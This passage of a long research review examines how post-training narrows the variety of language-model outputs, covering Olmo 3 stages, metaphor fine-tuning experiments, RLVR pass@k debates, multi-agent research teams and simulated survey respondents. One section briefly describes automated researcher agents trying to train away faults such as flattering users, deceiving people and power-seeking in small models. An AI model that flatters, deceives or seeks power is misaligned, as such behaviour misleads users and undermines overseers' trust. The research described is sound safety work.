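The Think and Instruct lines used the same methods in the same order but lost their diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Two teachers write similar solutions, and SFT trains the model to reproduce that narrow range, so little diversity is left for DPO to remove. This fits the finding that SFT does not inherently narrow a model.

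The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. By then diversity had fallen to 38% of its original level, and the second round of SFT raised it to 62%. This is good evidence that SFT can increase a model's diversity as well as reduce it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of teachers, because the two datasets differ in other ways and any retraining might restore some diversity to a collapsed model. The recommendation to collect SFT data from many models is sensible, but nobody has tested it here by changing only the number of teachers.

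RL-Zero kept its variety partly because its quality also stayed close to the base model's. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judging model picked RL-Zero's stories over the base model's only about half the time, but picked Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning also reduced diversity in the Instruct line, where it was the last stage. On GSM8K, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT.

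In the Think line's stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting words would have missed most of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated a Vendi Score, which uses the similarities between answers to estimate the effective number of different ones, without sorting them into groups. For 16 stories, it fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6.

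Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct answers only, 83% of the loss remained for instructions with checkable requirements and 57% to 64% for mathematics. Less than 10% remained for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so by this measure the variety that training removed there was mostly broken programs.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrowed the Think models' answers. They made the models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer. Accuracy fell, by 32% on some code and geometry problems, but the answers stayed about as similar to each other as before. The researchers conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at the time of use cannot fix it on their own. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, since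 they tried only one such change.

### What a single example can and cannot do

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the narrowing back further, to pretraining. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from post-trained checkpoints of Olmo 3 and of Tülu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. After SFT, the average cosine similarity was already 0.79 and 0.81 for the two sizes of Olmo 3, and 0.71 and 0.73 for the two sizes of Tülu 3. DPO raised these to between 0.80 and 0.84, and RLVR changed them by no more than 0.01. The prompts that produced the most repetitive answers were mostly the same at every stage.

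Olmo 3 was clearly repetitive before any preference training. The evidence that Tülu 3 was too is weaker, since DPO added about 0.09 to 0.10 to its scores. After SFT, the smaller Tülu 3 scored no higher than the answers with different ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues measured, if the two scales are comparable. The comparison also leaves out base models, because they need special prompts to answer, so it can't show how much SFT changed the scores.

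To test what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons the team was looking for. The examples taught the model only how to lay out a metaphor. For four of the five topics, the fine-tuned model still used one comparison more than any other, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia.

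The team then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained again. When the added example used the comparison that was already most common, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison's share after training was only 1% to 12%. A single example did not get the model to use implausible food comparisons, such as time as a sandwich. In a separate test on the time metaphor, one copy of an example was enough to increase the use of the river comparison, but the sandwich comparison needed five to seven copies.

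Base models can also strongly favour one answer with some prompts. When the base Llama model completed a plain sentence introducing a metaphor about time, its answers varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

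### Testing the case for pretraining

The experiment with repeated copies is evidence against the strongest version of that conclusion. Seven copies of one example make up less than 1% of a training set of about 1,000. If they can make a sandwich the model's usual metaphor for time, SFT can introduce a favourite answer, though not from a single example. Developers' SFT datasets contain millions of examples, so an answer that their teacher models often give could easily appear many times.

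A second version of the experiment, which updated all the model's weights instead of only a small added set, also favours the data as the explanation. After training on a single food metaphor for nostalgia, a cupcake, the model never produced the cupcake, but the photograph's share dropped from 79% to 32%. The river's share fell from 57% to 39% after training on the sandwich. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this, and the effect was small for doubt and hope. Still, it looks as though an odd example can reduce the most common metaphor's share without replacing it.

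The base model's favourites also depended on the prompt. Fortier and colleagues showed Llama three example metaphors before asking for one about time. When the examples were common, 82% of its completions compared time to a river. When they were less conventional, 27% did, and 71% used neither a river nor a thief, the two usual choices. Fine-tuning sometimes changed the favourite too. After the assistant-style opening, the base model most often compared language to a bridge, while the fine-tuned model most often compared it to a map. In a preliminary check, frequency in pretraining text did not by itself predict the favourites.

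Pretraining therefore seems to supply the likely candidates, while post-training strongly influences which one dominates and by how much. All three Olmo 3 lines had the same pretraining but ended with 38%, 34% and 93% of the base model's diversity, so pretraining alone cannot have determined the outcome. However, Fortier and colleagues' prompts suggest that part of the steep drop at SFT in the Think line may come from teaching the model to answer as an assistant at all, and only part from the narrowness of the two teachers' solutions. Giving the base model assistant-style prompts on the same 15 tasks would help to separate these two effects.

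### Asking for the other answer

A narrow default would matter less if users could get the alternatives by asking for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each pair of answers reflects opposite ends of one of six cultural values. For each value, they used multiple-choice questions to train one copy of a model towards each end, then tested both copies on new questions. They call the resulting concentration on the trained side "default collapse", and count a question as steerable if the model picks whichever side it is told to.

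Llama 3.1 was initially steerable on 88% of questions. After three passes through the SFT data, it chose the trained side by default on nearly every question and was steerable on only 0.9%. Its ability to identify which answer matched a described value fell from 76% to 11%. RLHF and DPO also reduced steerability, generally faster when the KL penalty was weaker.

Disagreement among raters gave limited protection against narrowing. Dierking and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels before RLHF. At the weakest KL penalty, the model chose the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, it still did so on 70%. RLHF thus exaggerated majorities in practice, as its training objective predicts.

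The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judging model scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant full agreement with the requested side. When the instruction went against the training, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models still argued mostly for the side they were told to take. Much of the near-total failure on multiple-choice questions may therefore be specific to the format used in training.

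Even on those questions the loss was reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the collapsed models to match answers to descriptions of values. Steerability rose to 95%, while the default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. The matching exercise used wording close to that of the steering test, which may have helped. Some retrained models also produced many malformed answers in free text. Still, the views came back so quickly that they had probably not disappeared from the models.

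The experiment is deliberately extreme, since developers do not usually train an assistant on only one side of a single value. Its results are encouraging for users who already know which alternative they want. They are less encouraging for a novelist who wants a metaphor nobody has thought of, because the novelist cannot name it in the prompt.

### One attempt or many

Mathematics and programming offer another way to look for narrowing, because a program can check whether any of many attempts is right. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

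1 − (1 − p)^k

so even a rare success counts when k is large. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If RLVR raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open-weight base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming problems and problems with images.

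Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap between the two models. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which counts against the idea that the penalty protects variety. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not teach it new ones.

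The crossover has held up. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which tested up to 256 attempts, again found that the GRPO-trained model led with few attempts and that the base model matched or passed it with more. Most of the dispute is about how to interpret the crossover.

One objection is that base models reach correct answers by guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using another language model to check the reasoning. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading solutions by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model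 solved. These checks covered few problems, so guessing could still account for some of the crossover in mathematics, but it is a poor explanation for the crossover in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that the decline occurs but attribute it to the choice of training problems. RLVR often samples only eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is already negligible. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can further concentrate the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data in their run, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%,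 while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Even during ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A fall in the total can therefore hide real gains. However, the base model might have solved some of these problems with more attempts, since 256 failures do not prove that its success rate is zero.

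Other work suggests that the training recipe matters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems at the edge of the base model's ability, where the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it samples a rare correct one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while a curriculum designed around the limits of the model's ability raised it by 9.8. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can combine simple skills into reasoning the base model did not produce.

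In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) models an AI system that divides its probability among a fixed set of strategies, which it uses across many problems. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, giving more probability to one strategy must reduce success on some other problems. This trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Because the set of strategies is fixed, the theorem shows how training can lose solutions but does not show whether training can create new ones.

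Standard RLVR often narrows the range of solutions a model can find over many attempts, but the size of the effect depends on the training recipe. The broader claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond the abilities of its base model is much less secure. The experiments behind it used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result.

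Pass@k also measures something different from the variety of answers to a single question. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher pass@k than its base model, yet Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety during distillation. These findings are compatible because a student model can learn to solve more problems while solving each one in fewer ways.

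### Open models with similar pretraining

If the candidate comparisons come from pretraining, models trained on similar text should often have the same most common comparison even before assistant training. Fortier and colleagues gave the assistant-style opening to three open-weight base models from different developers. The table shows each model's most common comparison and its share.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
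|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The most common metaphor is the same in all three models for doubt and for language. For hope, the models' most common metaphors are three versions of one idea. For time, Llama and Olmo have different most common metaphors, and Qwen's matches one of them. Nostalgia is the only topic for which all three are clearly different.

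Post-training may remove some of these differences. Fortier and colleagues print one answer from each post-trained checkpoint of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 to a request for a metaphor about time. All 12 answers compare time to a river, including the three from Olmo 3 7B, whose base model favoured comparing it to a thief. One answer per checkpoint is very little evidence, and the Allen Institute for AI post-trained both families, so similar training data could explain the match.

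Developers who pretrain on similar text and fine-tune on answers from the same few assistants will probably release models that give similar answers to many open-ended questions. More varied post-training data could change that, since both the Olmo 3 comparison and the metaphor experiments show that the data affect how narrow a model's answers become. A few unusual examples probably won't be enough when the base model already strongly favours one answer.

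## What repeated answers cost teams of agents and automated research

Narrow output matters little when a person wants one good answer, but it matters more when someone pays for many answers and expects them to differ. Developers increasingly run language models as agents, which work through a task in steps, for example by searching the web or writing and running code. They often put several agents on the same problem. If eight of ten agents try the same idea, the developer pays for ten attempts and tests at most three ideas.

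### How repetition makes a search more expensive

Suppose a problem has five plausible approaches, only one of them works, and nobody knows which. Each of N agents picks an approach without consulting the others. The average number of approaches that at least one agent tries is

Σ (1 − (1 − p)^N)

where the sum runs over the five approaches and p is the probability that an agent picks a given one. Each term has the same form as the pass@k formula. The table compares a model as concentrated as the river model, which picks one approach 80% of the time and the others 5% of the time each, with a model that picks all five equally often.

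| Agents | Approaches tried, concentrated model | Approaches tried, even model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Ten agents running the concentrated model have a 52% chance of trying the approach that works, compared with 89% for the even model. The concentrated model can still produce every approach, but because some are rare, it would need about 39 agents, roughly four times as many, to do as well.

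Five agents built on five models, each choosing a different favourite approach 80% of the time, would try 4.2 approaches on average. If all five models had the same favourite, the average would be 1.9, the same as with five copies of one model. Assigning each agent a different approach would guarantee that they try every approach, provided someone could list the approaches beforehand.

This arithmetic assumes that the model's most frequent answer is no more likely to work than the alternatives. If that answer is usually right, concentrating on it makes sense. Repetition can also help because a good idea may fail due to a bug and succeed on the next try. So the effect of repetition on real agents has to be measured.

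### Variety in machine-learning competitions

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure this in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*. They collected about 11,000 runs of AI research agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. In each run, an agent had to design and train a model for a task such as detecting toxic comments, and could earn a medal by the standards of the original human contest. The runs covered six language models and more than one scaffold, the software around the model that selects which ideas to develop.

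Each agent began by drafting up to five solutions. The researchers noted what type of machine-learning model each draft used, such as decision trees or a convolutional neural network, and measured the variety of types by their entropy. Agents with higher entropy won more medals. Agents running OpenAI's o3 or its open-weight gpt-oss models used an average of 3.5 types in their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for agents running the open-weight models Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. This correlation is weak evidence that variety helps, because a more capable model may both know more techniques and write better code.

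The same language model produced different amounts of variety in different scaffolds. With o3 in one scaffold, two types made up 70% of the drafts, while in another the four most common types made up 68%.

To test for a causal effect, the team ran DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the tasks, ten times each, in two scaffolds. The normal prompts included the agent's earlier drafts and instructions to try something different each time, starting with simple solutions and moving to more advanced ones. For the low-diversity version, the researchers removed these instructions and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. The share of tasks on which agents tried no more than two types rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in the other.

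About half of that fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use the same model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to use instead. On the remaining 20 tasks, the average fall was only about 4 or 5 points.

The T5 failures show how variety helps, because an agent that tries several approaches is more likely to find one it can get working. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate variety, since dropping the instruction to build up from simple to advanced solutions could have reduced the number of medals on its own. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this protection against failed implementations to matter less as agents become better programmers, while the benefit of exploring more of the possible solutions may grow. R1 dates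 from early 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different with current agents.

### Parallel agents in alignment research

Two projects from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave newer agents a research problem and reached different conclusions about variety. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel on how to train a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work on existing methods, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

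The agents shared their findings on a forum, and each was given a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. When Anthropic left out these starting points, all the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still scored almost three times the human result, at a little under 0.69, but this was well below 0.97. The report presents this as a lesson from a few trials of the set-up, so the exact gap may be partly due to chance. Still, writing one vague sentence for each agent is a very easy remedy.

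The later project found no such benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team looked for training methods that would reduce one of ten faults, such as flattering the user or deceiving people, in a small open-weight model. The researchers sorted every proposed method into a family and used entropy to measure the variety of proposals. Variety did not correlate with the team's progress. It stayed roughly level, with a slight decline, while scores kept improving.

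Variety hardly changed in that test, so the result is weak evidence about what a large change would do. In a more informative test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the five agents in a team five different ideas from human researchers to start with, and this did not improve the results.

The agents had converged heavily. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach already known from the literature. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization. But on two of the faults, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once it gave better scores. An agent that quickly abandons a failing approach needs less variety in its starting approaches than the R1 agents, which kept returning to T5.

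The differences between the two projects may explain the disagreement. Agents in the August study worked on well-known faults with an established literature and all read the same survey of it, so the idea they commonly favoured was probably good. They could also drop the human idea after giving it a fair try. The April agents faced a problem on which existing methods had recovered less than a quarter of the gap. It seems plausible that variety helps more when nobody has a good method yet, though neither project tested this directly. In both projects, agents could see from a score within hours whether an idea worked, which isn't possible in much research.

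### What happens when agents confer

Many systems have agents with different roles, such as sceptic, specialist and generalist, discuss their ideas in the hope of producing new ones. Chen, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. For each way of organising a team, they ran 50 separate discussions per topic, each of which produced one written proposal. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. The main measure was the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different answers and which Karouzos and colleagues also used for Olmo 3. When five experts judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, the score matched their judgement 87% of the time.

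The agents' roles made a large difference. Teams of early-career researchers without a senior member scored 8.08. Teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65, although one might expect them to be the most varied. The experts' proposals were rated somewhat higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and graded the proposals.

Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the loss to agents deferring to the senior figure and no longer exploring. Their own comparisons make this less clear, because teams under a designated leader produced proposals that clustered about as tightly as those of teams with no roles or hierarchy. When all agents talked as equals, senior characters produced more variety than junior ones. The researchers conclude that expertise does harm only when combined with hierarchy. A simpler reading is that DeepSeek-V3's discussions are narrow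 by default and only some casts of characters broaden them.

Adding agents did little to increase the variety of ideas. The Vendi Score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. The undivided scores are therefore about 3.1 and 3.3, so more than doubling the team raised the effective number of ideas by only around 6%. This is not surprising, since each discussion produced one proposal however many agents took part, while seven agents working alone would have produced seven.

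The format of the discussion also affected how varied the ideas were. Under the nominal group technique, a method from research on human brainstorming, each member writes down ideas before seeing anyone else's. Agents that used it started with more varied ideas than agents in an ordinary debate. When the team was split into subgroups, variety recovered partway through and criticism continued for longer. Both formats limit how much the agents influence each other before they have their own ideas.

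Other work on group discussion is more favourable. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, a 2025 factorial experiment, found that more agents, longer exchanges and more varied characters each made the ideas more diverse. GPT-4, the only judge of quality, also rated the final proposals as more feasible when the critics were more varied. These results only partly conflict with those of Chen, Tong and colleagues, who also found that total variety rose with team size but criticised how little each extra agent added. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a simulated research community called VirSci, which scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. VirSci performed best with eight members, five rounds of discussion and a diversity setting of 50%, rather than with the most varied team.

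Repeated revision can also make ideas more alike, even when the instruction is to make them bolder. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the diversity of product ideas as one minus their average cosine similarity. An agent that revised its ideas twice to make them bolder scored 0.575. When a person chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution, the score was 0.739. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas.

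Deference is one likely reason discussion narrows the range of ideas in a group. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), models moved their opinions towards those of their peers more than people did. If the same holds for research ideas, a team of different models could start with varied ideas and lose much of that variety through discussion.

It is less clear how much the choice of model limits the diversity of a team's ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues found that when models worked alone, the more heavily aligned ones wrote proposals that were more alike, without a matching gain in quality. But these models came from different developers and differed in much more than alignment. GPT-5.1 tended to stay in the same narrow range of ideas whatever characters and discussion formats they tried. This fits poorly with their broader claim that the collapse comes mainly from the structure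 of the interaction rather than from a shortcoming of the models.

### Conversations with no outside input

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another with no topic, goal or assigned expertise, and used software to give each copy reminders of earlier exchanges. They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. Further experiments, mostly of 200 rounds, brought the total to ten models.

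The researchers split each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and computed an embedding for each block. They then measured how far the conversation had moved from its first block, and how far it was from other conversations between copies of the same model. The vocabulary kept growing throughout, but the meaning changed little. The average cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.192. In a separate comparison on six topics, Reddit discussions moved 0.14 further from their starting points than model-written text of the same length.

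There is much stronger evidence that the models stayed close to where they began than that they steadily ran out of ideas. Between the early and late parts of the conversations, a version of the Vendi Score fell by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single model responding to its own earlier output levelled off in the same way, so the effect does not require agents to influence each other. Kong and colleagues suggest that the growing transcript is responsible. In Llama 3 8B, they found that some attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier in the text, increasingly picked out sequences that had already dominated the conversation and made them more likely to recur. They present this as a possible explanation, and it comes from one small model.

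None of the 13 kinds of countermeasure tested reliably made conversations broader while keeping them coherent. They included prompts that asked for variety, characters based on the biographies of famous scholars, larger groups, a different memory system and random interruptions every 30 rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the average distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02, probably because an encoder produces similar embeddings for different stretches of near-random text.

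Several of the countermeasures required access to the weights. Kong and colleagues altered Llama 3 8B's internal activations to make it less inclined to agree with its conversation partner. This reduced the tendency by 58%, but the conversations did not become more varied, which is evidence against deference as the main cause here. They also trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity. This was the only intervention that significantly increased the distance between separate conversations, because each one broke down into a different kind of repetitive nonsense.

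This set-up is very different from a working research team. Agents that read papers and run experiments keep receiving new information, as Anthropic's agents did with every score. Kong and colleagues limit their conclusions to closed conversations, and their results are best read as a warning against expecting new ideas from agents that only talk to each other.

### Mixed teams and uncensored models

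Two of the countermeasures Kong and colleagues tried used open-weight models. One replaced three copies of the same model with a team of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. The other used Cydonia-24B and Noromaid-20B, open-weight models that members of the public had fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests. Neither reliably increased the range of a conversation or the distance between conversations.

The result for the uncensored models shows that safety refusals are not what keeps these conversations narrow. Kong and colleagues did not test any base models, so the experiment does not show how those would behave. The two uncensored derivatives are still fine-tuned chat models, and removing refusals leaves most of their post-training in place. In the Olmo 3 experiments, the largest losses of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which a further round of fine-tuning to loosen refusals does not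 undo.

The mixed team is stronger evidence, but only three mixed conversations were available, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. In a check on five models, estimates of the distance between conversations based on three runs had an average standard error of 0.066. For Phi-4, it was 0.108.

Mixing models in one conversation also differs from collecting their separate work. Kong and colleagues compared each mixed conversation with its own beginning, to see whether a mixed team moves further from its starting point, and with other conversations by the same trio, to see whether the results vary each time. Someone who ran three models separately and pooled the results would need to know how much the models' outputs differ from each other.

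Their data are more encouraging on that point. After hundreds of rounds of conversation, a simple classifier could still tell which of five models had written a passage. It gave the correct model an average probability of 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.97 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.72 for GPT-4-mini, where guessing would give 0.20. The models also drifted in different directions on several scales, such as individualism to collectivism, without converging. The classifier may have recognised a model's style more than its ideas, so this is only modest evidence of useful variety.

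*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) looked at separate ideas from different models and found a small gain in variety. It scored how widely research ideas ranged within a field, giving AI ideas 0.554 and an equal number of papers by human authors 0.599. The score was 0.570 between ideas from different language models and 0.572 between ideas from different agent frameworks. If these figures are comparable, changing the model closes about a third of the gap with people, roughly the same as keeping the model and changing the software around it.

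Chen, Tong and colleagues also built mixed teams from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking of team structures stayed the same, so a badly organised discussion reduces variety in mixed teams too. The unchanged ranking doesn't show whether mixing models increased variety overall.

The case for mixed teams therefore remains stronger in theory than in experiments on open-ended work. In theory, models that favour different approaches cover more of them for the same money, and one model can attempt what another cannot get working. They might also catch each other's errors where they don't share them. Chen, Tong and colleagues cite Hong and Page's older result on human problem-solving, that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able individuals, but they add that this depends on the members remaining independent. Running different models separately and comparing their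 ideas afterwards would keep them independent, which constant conversation does not, and it is no harder to organise.

Some tasks benefit little from a varied team. When Chen, Tong and colleagues had agents write on physics and policy, the results were much more alike than research proposals in AI. They think this is appropriate, because established facts limit the range of good answers and demanding variety might lead agents to invent answers.

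### Simulated populations

Researchers run surveys partly to learn how much people's answers vary. Social scientists have begun to replace human respondents with language models, a method called silicon sampling. They give the model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would. If the simulated people agree more than real people do, the survey will show a consensus that does not exist.

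Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested this on 277 professional philosophers who had made their views public. For each philosopher, they gave a model details such as areas of specialisation and the country and year of their doctorate, then asked it 100 philosophical questions. They coded answers from 0 for rejecting a view to 1 for accepting it, and calculated how much the answers to each question varied.

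| Respondents | Average variance per question |
|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on philosophers' answers | 0.028 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 |

The philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. Open weights made no consistent difference, since Llama was among the most varied models and Mistral and Qwen were close to GPT-5.1. In the models' answers, specialists in a field also tended to hold the same views, even where the real specialists did not.

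Some of the shortfall comes from the design. Shi and Haupt ran every model at a temperature of 0, which always selects the most likely answer. If 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view, even a model that has learned this exactly will simulate all of them accepting it at that setting. Repeating the experiment at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the missing disagreement the models have learned but do not express. The comparison is also uneven because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, probably those they knew most about, while the models answered between 36% and 70%.

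Shi and Haupt trained the fine-tuned Llama in the table with DPO on 3,434 examples of real philosophers' positions, each paired with the opposite position as the rejected answer. The relationships between the model's answers to different questions became more realistic, but the variance of its answers fell by a third, even though the training data recorded disagreement. One would expect this from DPO, because its optimum exaggerates majorities.

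*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls low variance a consistent finding in simulated survey samples. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 37 models two questionnaires about performance and engagement at work. The median model's answers had a standard deviation 0.55 times the human figure on one questionnaire and 0.47 times on the other.

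Averaging the answers of all 37 models matched the human data less closely than any single model did, scoring 0.56 on the paper's measure of resemblance, because averaging cancels the differences between respondents. Drawing each simulated respondent from a different model would avoid that problem. It might even improve the match, since the models resembled one another (0.73) only about as much as they resembled people (0.71), which suggests that they did not all make the same errors.

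How much mixing models would help to simulate a population depends on how much the models disagree when they play a human role. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared different models' answers to 1,310 items from psychological questionnaires. The typical variance between the answers was 0.87 with a neutral prompt and 0.34 when the prompt asked the models to answer as a human would. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the request to imitate a person may not fully explain the drop. Still, a researcher who mixes models to simulate a population could get much less disagreement than the same models show with a neutral prompt.

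## Do different models give different answers to open questions?

The simplest way to find out whether models differ is to ask many models the same open question many times, without agents or discussions, and compare the answers.

### More than 70 models and 100 prompts

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this on a large scale. They started with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, and used GPT-4o to separate requests with one right answer from those with several. The 26,070 requests with several right answers became a dataset called Infinity-Chat. It includes requests for a joke about electric vehicles, a motto for a social media page and the benefits of hardwood floors.

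About three quarters of the requests that GPT-4o sorted this way counted as open-ended. *NoveltyBench*, which also used GPT-4o as a filter, had found that the vast majority of real requests were not. One likely reason for the difference is that Infinity-Chat includes many requests for explanations and problem-solving, where answers can be worded in many ways but don't always allow for many ideas. Mode collapse may therefore affect more of people's everyday use than *NoveltyBench* suggests, though how much more depends on how "open-ended" is defined.

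The main test used 100 of these prompts. Three people checked each one, and a majority agreed that 89 were open-ended. More than 70 models then answered every prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1. They included closed models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and others.

For each model and prompt, Jiang and colleagues averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. For 25 models chosen as the largest or strongest in their families, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across the full list of models, the share was lower, at 70%, because small models repeat themselves less. The smallest Qwen2 model, with half a billion parameters, averaged above 0.8 on only 20 of the 100 prompts.

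Different models also gave similar answers. Across pairs of the 25 models, the average similarity between their answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and the closed GPT-4o. When the prompt asked for a short description of a line of slim iPhone cases, both of these models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth, though this is less surprising because both came from Alibaba.

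The researchers also tested whether the most similar answers come from one model or several. The 25 models gave 1,250 answers in total to each prompt, and the researchers picked the 50 most alike. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from a single model. On average, they came from about eight models.

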